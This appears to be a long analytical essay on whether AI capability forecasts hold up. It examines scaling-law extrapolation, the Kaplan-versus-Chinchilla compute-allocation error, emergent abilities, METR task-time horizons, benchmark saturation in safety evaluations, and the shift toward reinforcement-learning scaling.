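Similar curves appear in fields far from language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a curve fitted to models of particle collisions, using only runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The curve predicted the loss of five later models, with up to 113 times as much compute, to within 1%.

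Errors stated as a percentage of total loss make forecasts look better than they are, because the loss changes so little as compute grows. Suppose that half of the loss at the target lies above the floor and that α is 0.05. A forecast of no improvement at all from 300 times more compute would then be off by only about 16%. On the same assumptions, an error of 0.2% in loss is equivalent to misjudging the necessary compute by about 8%, Farseer's 0.50% by about 22%, and the Chinchilla formula's 2.68% by a factor of nearly three. Delphi's forecast is still excellent by this standard, but the Chinchilla formula's forecasts look rather poor.

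A bigger limitation is that Delphi's runs were small. The largest used about a third of GPT-3's compute, and probably less than a thousandth of what the largest runs of 2025 used. The leading developers have certainly fitted curves to larger runs. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But outsiders can't examine those fits or count any forecasts that failed.

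Amodei's forecast needs only a short extrapolation, though. In the June essay he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". If compute grows threefold to fivefold a year, that means 3 to 25 times today's compute. Researchers who tuned their runs carefully have repeatedly forecast loss to within about 1% across gaps of a hundredfold or more. The loss curve is therefore unlikely to be the first part of his argument to fail, unless something changes at the frontier that doesn't happen in smaller models. The case for extrapolating across the next thousandfold increase in compute is much weaker.

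### How a trusted fit misled developers

In a 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls with compute. They also advised developers on how to use a larger compute budget, but this advice turned out to be wrong.

A developer with extra compute has to divide it between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed them would make the model 5.4 times as large and, since compute is about 6ND, use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 the Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, put the exponent at 0.50, so that model and data should each grow 3.2 times. The gap widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, the 2020 rule calls for a model about five times as large as the 2022 rule does, trained on a fifth of the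 data.

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens for each of its 175 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better spent training a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, which would also have been much cheaper to run.

The team was careful, but later work summarised in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) traces most of its error to details of the experiments, including the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), the number of examples in each batch, and which operations the researchers counted as compute. Such mistakes do harm mainly when they affect some models more than others. If a schedule suits large models better than small ones, for example, the small models finish with a higher loss than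 they needed to, and the line fitted through all the points is too steep. This error is hard to notice because the points still lie on a smooth line.

The range of the data can also skew the estimate. In the same paper, Zhao and Ren look at 245 runs from the Chinchilla study. The smaller runs alone give an exponent of about 0.67, much closer to Kaplan's number than Chinchilla's. Correcting for the curve's gradual bend lowers it to about 0.53. They also prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the best exponent drifts as budgets grow, so perhaps no single exponent could have been right.

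According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the Chinchilla study's data in 2024 and found that one of its published fits matched the data poorly, and that its error bars were implausibly narrow because the fitting program had stopped too early. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found systematic biases in the study's most popular method, which fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute. The study's advice to train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter held up fairly well in another reanalysis, but Li and colleagues think it works only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and that larger models need more data per parameter.

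This history gives reasons both to trust the forecast and to doubt it. The 2020 finding that matters most for the forecast, that loss keeps falling smoothly, still held after the correction. The mistake cost developers money and left them with worse models than they could have had for the same compute, so it made scaling look less effective than it was. But an error in a basic number lasted for two years in a field full of people with a strong financial interest in finding it. Hoffmann and colleagues found it by running different experiments, not by studying the curve more closely.

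### What would make the curve a law

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past cases logically guarantees the next one, so even a perfect record of forecasts would not guarantee that the next forecast is right. Defending extrapolation on the grounds that it has worked well so far is circular, because that defense is itself an extrapolation from the past.

Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and people examine it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first examined after that date would be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

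A grue-like scaling law, in which loss follows the power law up to 10²⁸ FLOP and then stays constant, fits every training run to date as well as the ordinary power law does. Hardly anyone would believe it, but the measurements can't be the reason.

Goodman's own answer was that people have a long record of successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue". They have started to build up such a record with power laws for loss, in translation, speech and image recognition and now in particle physics. I think it is more useful here to ask what would cause a break in the curve. Nobody knows of anything that would cause one at exactly 10²⁸ FLOP. If somebody showed that developers would run out of new text at about that point, a forecast of a break there should be taken seriously.

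Goodman also separated regularities that support predictions from those that don't. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think the next piece will, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the man next to him is too. The difference seems to be whether something about copper produces the pattern. A good fit can't show whether something similar produces the loss curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns that a fitted power law "summarizes a regime" without identifying the mechanism behind it. It lists changes in the data and contamination (test material that leaks into the training data) among the things that can break the pattern. A theory of why the curve exists would help identify which changes matter.

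### Why loss might follow a power law

One explanation for why the measured exponents are so small is that a model needs many more parameters to represent its inputs at a finer resolution. Every possible input can be treated as a point on a surface with d dimensions, one for each independent way in which inputs can vary. A model with more parameters can divide this surface into smaller cells and fit each cell more closely, but halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many of them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* derives the simplest version of this argument, in which the error falls at least as fast as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of parameters. If d is 20, the exponent is 0.05, and halving this bound on the error takes about a million times as many parameters. The argument assumes regular cells, and real networks may divide up their inputs quite differently.

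Another explanation starts from rare patterns. Suppose that text contains a huge number of patterns, ranked from common to rare. The pattern at rank r turns up with a frequency proportional to r^(−ζ), and not knowing it adds an amount proportional to r^(−β) to the loss. Suppose also that a model learns each pattern the first time it sees it. After D examples, the common patterns are all familiar and the loss that remains comes from rarer ones. Zhao and Ren work out that this remainder falls as a power of D, with the exponent

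α = (β − 1) / ζ

For instance, α is 0.05 when β = 1.1 and ζ = 2. On this account, the loss curve is smooth because there is always a slightly rarer pattern left to learn, and learning each one lowers the loss slightly less than learning the one before.

A third family of theories describes data by its spectrum, a list of the directions in which the data vary, ordered by strength. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, if these strengths follow a power law, the loss follows one as a result. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the tasks in a model's training data, and derives separate exponents for data and model size from how the parts of an output depend on one another.

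The last two explanations show that loss must follow a power law if pattern frequencies or spectra do, so they partly assume the result. This is still progress, because the assumption can be checked in some cases without training a model. Word frequencies, for example, roughly follow a power law. The assumption also gives a reason to expect the curve to continue for as long as the data keep the same structure. But several mechanisms can produce the same exponent, so a good fit doesn't identify which one is responsible.

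A stronger test would be to calculate the exponent from the text alone, before anyone trains a model on it. Majumdar notes that other researchers have recently called this a central open problem. He offers his own derivation and credits Cagnetta and colleagues with a derivation of the data exponent. The field has progressed since 2017, when Hestness and colleagues could not explain any of the slopes they had measured, but no theory has yet matched the plain fitted curves' record of successful advance predictions.

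### Whether theory says where the curve ends

These theories agree that the power law can't go on forever, but they differ on how it ends. In the rare-patterns model, the power law continues if there are infinitely many patterns. If the number is finite, the excess loss eventually starts to shrink faster than a power law, because the model has seen almost all of them. A developer might take this downward bend in the curve for good news, but after a burst of improvement there would be almost none left to gain.

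Majumdar describes the floor as the uncertainty about an output that remains once you know the input. It doesn't depend on the model, so scaling can't lower it, but a fuller input can. If a model has to guess how a stranger's email continues, much of its error comes from not knowing the stranger, and earlier emails would reduce that error. The floor in a scaling law is therefore a limit on prediction from particular inputs, and it changes when a developer gives the model search tools or longer documents.

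None of this gives the compute at which the curve flattens. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closest, with a formula that predicts the floor from a measured property of the training text, but the prediction is sensitive to measurement error. With the paper's own coefficients, a 10% error in that measurement moves the predicted floor by 0.141. This is about as much as the loss falls on the first of the two imaginary fits above when compute increases from 1,000 to 10,000 units (about 0.15). More data does not reduce the measurement error.

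## Whether lower loss brings new capabilities

A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. So the second premise, that lower loss brings new capabilities, needs its own evidence.

Most tokens in the average loss have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is a decisive step in a mathematical argument. If the loss on those tokens falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the probability the model gives the right step rises from about 14% to about 61%, but the average loss falls by only 0.0015. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model was off by about 0.2%, which is 0.004 on a loss of 2. So a model could go from bad to fairly good at mathematics while its average loss changed by less than the error in an excellent forecast.

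### How steady progress can look sudden

Tasks with many steps make the link between loss and ability even harder to see. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of success is that probability to the power of ten.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
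| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 80% is the biggest improvement in the table, but it raises success on the ten-step task by only 11 percentage points. Going from 80% to 95% raises it by another 49 points. A developer who tested only the 50-step task would see almost no successes until accuracy per step was well above 90%, and might then conclude that the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

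The same arithmetic shows how small improvements in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A model with 95% accuracy per step has an even chance of getting through about 14 steps, and one with 97.5% accuracy has an even chance of getting through about 27. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. No real task follows this formula exactly, because models can notice and fix some of their mistakes and steps differ in difficulty.

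### The dispute over emergence

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, which makes addition like the tasks in the table. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. When the team added more test questions, they also found that some small models had been doing slightly better than chance.

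Later work supports part of each position. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that some apparent jumps are artefacts of scoring thresholds. But it also cites Du and colleagues (2024), who found that some skills begin to appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain level. A smoother score therefore removes some of the jumps, but it is still unclear how many of the remaining ones are real.

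People also often care most about the all-or-nothing score. A program may not run if one line is wrong, and a single wrong step invalidates a proof. Schaeffer's reply explains why an ability can seem to come from nowhere, but a hospital or bank that has to deal with the ability still faces a sudden change. The reply helps a forecaster only if somebody finds the smoother score before the jump and works out how it relates to the all-or-nothing score.

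Researchers can measure some abilities that look absent in an ordinary test by letting the model try many times. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts will almost certainly fail a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

### Forecasting test scores

Several recent studies skip loss and forecast scores directly. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their formula for accuracy Q at training compute C is

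−log Q = A / C^α

with A and α fitted separately for each benchmark. To see what it implies, take α = 0.3, so that ten times the compute halves the left side. Halving the negative logarithm of a number is the same as taking its square root, so a model that starts at 1% accuracy goes to 10%, then 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with each tenfold increase. The gains start small, peak in the middle and shrink again, although the formula has no break in it anywhere.

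The team fitted this formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was smallest on a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, at 5.6. Predicting an intermediate measure such as loss first, and then predicting scores from it, was less accurate because the errors of the two steps compound.

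If training compute grows threefold to fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes only 14 to 21 months. The fit also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because their results were too noisy to help. Excluding them is sensible for making accurate predictions, but the dispute over emergence is about these cases, where an ability has not yet begun to show.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far ahead such forecasts work. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and sampled many answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems. They then tried to predict the success rate of the model trained with the most compute, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, from models trained with less and less. For success in one attempt or within 100, the forecasts were useful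 only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For success within 10,000 attempts, the threshold was about a thirtieth.

Even within that range, the error in the negative logarithm of the success rate levelled off at about 10%. For a model that truly solves 10% of the problems, an error of that size means predicting between 8% and 13%. At recent growth rates, compute increases a hundredfold in three to four years, so forecasts over that range would be useful for planning if the largest models behave like Pythia, which used less than a ten-thousandth as much compute.

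The same study shows how misleading a fitted limit can be. The formula that best fitted the single-attempt results of all the Pythia models had a ceiling, which implied that no amount of compute would raise success on GSM8K above about 14%. But the largest Delphi model, with about five times the compute of the largest Pythia, scored 25.9%, so a forecaster who took the ceiling for a limit on all language models would have been wrong. The two families differ in their training data and methods, so the ceiling was probably a limit of Pythia's recipe or of the fit.

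*Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses the harder case, in which small models score close to zero. The Delphi models do so on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP, so their scores below that point show no trend to extend. The team made the test easier by giving the models varying amounts of help. In one version, they showed the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words showing, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model, so the team could fit one formula to both, then set the help to zero to predict accuracy on the original test.

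In a variant where a stronger model influenced the choice of each word, a fit to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including much harder ones, hints cut the median error from 21 to 4.3 points.

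A 13-point error is less serious than it sounds when converted to compute. With α = 0.3, predicting 13% when the true figure is 26% is equivalent to misjudging compute by a factor of about four, or roughly a year of growth.

Hints thus make some abilities predictable across three orders of magnitude, a real advance on 2022. But someone must first write the problems and solve them, or have a stronger model that can. The headline comparison also left out families in which every model scored zero without help, so it can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

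All of these studies predict averages. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also noted that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on individual problems, even though the average trend was smooth. Hu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between average loss and scores on whole tasks.

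### Loss and ability in the newest models

Some of the clearest evidence on how loss relates to ability comes from developers' own models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a general measure of capability.

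In that case ability rose while loss stayed still, but in 2026 loss seems to have started falling faster without a matching speed-up in ability. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that since February 2026 the loss had fallen about seven times as fast as before, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. If loss determined ability in a simple way, scores on general measures of capability should have started rising faster too. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two such measures, ECI and MCI, show no matching break in trend.

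Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a longer written answer. A model that reasons well over thousands of tokens could make up for a higher loss on each one. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, so the steep fall in loss may not last. That would explain the sudden drop, but not why the capability scores did not jump with it.

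These cases weaken the strictest form of the second premise, that a given loss always brings a given level of ability. Amodei's forecast relies on a looser version, which they weaken less. Lorica points out that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

### How long a task a model can finish

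Another approach ignores loss and compute and extends the trend in ability over time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known version. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act on a computer, and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer for people. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, as measured by the time people need. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

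From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, and recent growth has been faster. In January 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, on which the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that multiplies it by about 17 in a year. The previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the same period, or a factor of about 10 a year.

The last precise time horizon that METR researchers discussed in detail was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, that interval spans about eleven months of progress.

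The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent rate, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about three and a half months. But if METR happened to recruit more skilled people for the harder tasks, the slope could also be wrong, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

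Even a well-measured slope leaves the future shape of the curve uncertain. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in early data would greatly change the estimate of where such a curve levels off, a problem similar to that of the unknown floor. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but finds that the data fit other paths too.

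Some doublings of task length are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI changes with the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moving through the easier range would have seemed to improve faster than they really did, and a forecaster who extrapolated that rate could expect too much.

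A careful forecaster recently underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. She had extrapolated the long-run trend from a model at about 5 hours, then added a little in case the recent faster growth continued. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she was guessing more than 100 hours by December. She was right about the direction and broad shape of the trend, and mostly underestimated how much steeper it had recently become.

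A forecaster also needs to know why a slope changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses ECI, an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, to show that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that models trained to reason at length appeared. Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. If both companies gained once from the same new technique, a forecaster shouldn't expect the rate to double again. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research, in which case progress could well accelerate further.

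The trend also comes from fairly tidy tasks, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's published figures for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

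A constant 33-fold gap between the tests and real work would amount to a lag of about five doublings, or 15 months at the recent pace, with both improving at the same rate. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. That would mean slower progress on real work. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, but this comparison is the important one for anyone who uses the trend to predict effects on jobs or research.

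### When models outgrow the tests

A test can only measure models that pass part of it and fail the rest. If models fail everything, there is no trend to extend, which is why researchers use hints. If they pass nearly everything, the test is saturated, and a much better model would get almost the same score.

By early 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR noted in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. When an agent fails so few tasks, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve, which explains the wide interval. METR called the newly expanded set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, and from May it warned on its website that measurements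 above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks helps, but it is slow and expensive. Timing one person's attempt at a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks. Cotra also doubts that the measure will still make sense at that length. Several people can't easily divide an hour of debugging, but they can usually split a project of many months into pieces and work on them at the same time. If AI agents can do each piece and pass on good notes, a model with an 80-hour horizon might manage projects of almost any size.

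On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, though newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Grades like these show progress, but it is hard to fit a curve to them.

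Anthropic has the same problem with its own safety tests. For its February 2026 risk report, it had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR reviewed the report and found that most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, and asked Anthropic for measures that would give earlier warning.

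Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's August risk report on the unreleased model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its models were improving quickly and its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". At least one test still showed gains. On a measure of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

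Saturation also weakens the case for extrapolation, because each new test starts a new trend. METR's revision in January shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 to 89 days, mostly because the tasks changed. Estimates for some versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A forecaster who combines results from several generations of tests into one trend has to assume that the tests all measure the same thing.

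### Something new, and what it will be

It is much easier to predict that something new will appear than to predict what. Suppose that there are 20 abilities that models lack today, and that each has a 15% chance of appearing next year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appears is

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96

or 96%. A forecaster can be almost certain of something new and still think that any particular ability will probably not arrive. On average three of the 20 will appear. A safety team with time to prepare for only three, and no way of telling which are likelier, should expect to be ready for about one in seven of those that do. In reality the abilities are not independent, since a halt to scaling would delay most of them, so the 96% is too high for these numbers. The gap between the two kinds of forecast remains.

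METR's time horizon is a fair summary of a model's performance on a group of tasks but a poor guide to any one task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across fields.

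None of the forecasts in this section named in advance the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, or a particular cybersecurity ability, and their methods could not have done so. A curve fitted to GSM8K scores predicts only GSM8K scores. METR's trend predicts a length of time, and Cotra's January forecast of that length was about software. Giving hints requires a worked solution or a stronger model, and before November 2026 nobody had a solution to the Riemann hypothesis to reveal word by word. Pachocki's prediction comes closest to linking loss to discoveries, but it does not name the capabilities.

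Someone may well have predicted one of these results in print. People have long speculated that AI would settle famous conjectures or find serious security flaws, and among thousands of predictions for 2026, a few were bound to come true. To show skill, a forecaster would have to publish a list of abilities with dates and thresholds, then count the misses as well as the hits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the limit on mathematics at the time and did not forecast how long it would last, but a reader who planned on it lasting would have been wrong within about nine months.

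Safety work often needs forecasts of specific capabilities. To test whether a model can help someone break into a power grid, a team has to build a realistic network, find experts who can judge the attempts and decide beforehand what result would stop a release. The team can't plan these tests knowing only that the next model will be better in general. Even once the model is finished, its developer may not immediately know whether it has a dangerous capability. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

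Hinted tests look like the most promising tool for predicting dangers that people can already describe. A team could give small models part of the solution to a hacking problem, measure how much help they need, and estimate the scale at which models would need none. *Hinted Scaling Laws* suggests this use, but its published tests cover only mathematics and exam questions, and a real attack involves far more steps and has no answer key. Developers have to search the finished model for abilities that nobody has thought to test, and what they find has surprised them before. Amodei, for example, was surprised that GPT-3 could write Python.

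## Whether the trend survives a change of training method

The forecast's third premise is that more compute will keep making AI more capable even when developers change how they use it. Since 2024, they have put more of it into reinforcement learning and inference.

### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei told Patel that he has held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It wasn't only about language models. Other researchers were then scaling up RL to play games such as Go and Dota, and some worked on robotics or treated reasoning as a separate problem. Amodei's idea was that clever techniques matter little in any of these fields and that only a few things matter much. He recalled seven:

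1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective (the score that training tries to improve) that can keep scaling
6. and 7. two items about normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculations numerically stable

Predicting the next token and reaching a goal are both such objectives, so the hypothesis, as Amodei remembers it, included RL from the start. He says Anthropic now sees the same scaling in RL that it saw in pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks. Researchers had published a scaling law for RL a few months before Patel told Amodei that none was publicly known, but it covered much less compute than the pretraining curves do.

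Amodei also expects RL to generalise as pretraining did. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers, and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and could pick up patterns that nobody had taught it. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the list with a crude linear regression. He thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

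The comparison is plausible, but GPT-2's varied training text could be collected from the web with little effort. Companies have to build or buy most of their RL tasks, so reaching the same breadth could take much longer.

### Why Sutton can accept one claim and doubt the other

Amodei considers his hypothesis basically the same as the one in Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have beaten all others by a large margin, and he attributes this to the steadily falling cost of computation. He says researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best approach, but then far more computation becomes available. He concludes that researchers shouldn't build in ideas about space, objects or symmetry, only methods that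 can discover such things.

Sutton's essay compares kinds of method and doesn't imply that any particular general method will reach human level, whereas Amodei's hypothesis is much closer to a claim that his seven ingredients are enough. Sutton can therefore stand by his essay and still doubt language models. The practice environments that Patel objected to on Sutton's behalf, such as one that teaches Excel, even look a little like the hand-built knowledge that the essay warns against.

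Amodei answered that Anthropic doesn't try to cover every skill with RL, just as pretraining doesn't cover every possible sentence. The aim is to train on enough variety for the model to generalise. He also thinks the comparison with a human learner is slightly off, because people start with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. Training may therefore be between evolution and learning. Once trained, models adapt well to what they read in a long input.

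Patel wasn't satisfied and asked why, if models can already learn as they work, companies pay for environments that teach them to use Slack. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic.

Several researchers side with Sutton. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led RL research at DeepMind. His AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games and beat Stockfish, the program grandmasters train against. In April he raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company trying to build superintelligence that learns from experience alone. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is working on models that predict an abstract summary of the world instead of words or pixels. Demis Hassabis thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

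None of these projects has yet overtaken language models, and the article itself finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Chess also has clear rules and a winner, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about whether AI can learn a job where performance isn't scored.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, according to TIME, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the leading companies were getting diminishing returns from scaling, and The Information reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had disappointed in internal tests. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collected the details, which came from anonymous employees. Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was progressing more slowly than its developers expected. Anthropic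 had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which reportedly performed worse than expected for its size and cost.

Anthropic told TIME that it had not "seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws", and Altman posted that "there is no wall". Amodei saw no levelling off either, but he said that progress "could stop at any time" and that he wondered with each new model whether it would be the one that didn't improve. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had predicted a wall since 2022, thought the companies had now hit it. Ilya Sutskever, once a strong believer in scaling, also said that gains from bigger models had plateaued.

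The employees and Anthropic could both have been right. Scaling laws predict loss, while the employees were complaining about what the models could do, and no company had published its losses. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also hard to match. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, told TIME that it had taken about 100 times more compute, and that another such step would need up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had. If equal multiplications of compute bring equal gains, a tenfold increase should bring only half the gain of a hundredfold one, so Orion was bound to look like a smaller advance than GPT-4 had. Sevilla also gathered that people inside the companies had expected a model that could write a PhD thesis.

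OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released o1-preview, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. According to TIME, employees reportedly called it "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that the underlying model was no larger than GPT-4o. Its successor, o3, scored far above GPT-4o on a general measure of capability, though the two models had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, broke the earlier pattern of each new GPT being about a hundred times larger than the last.

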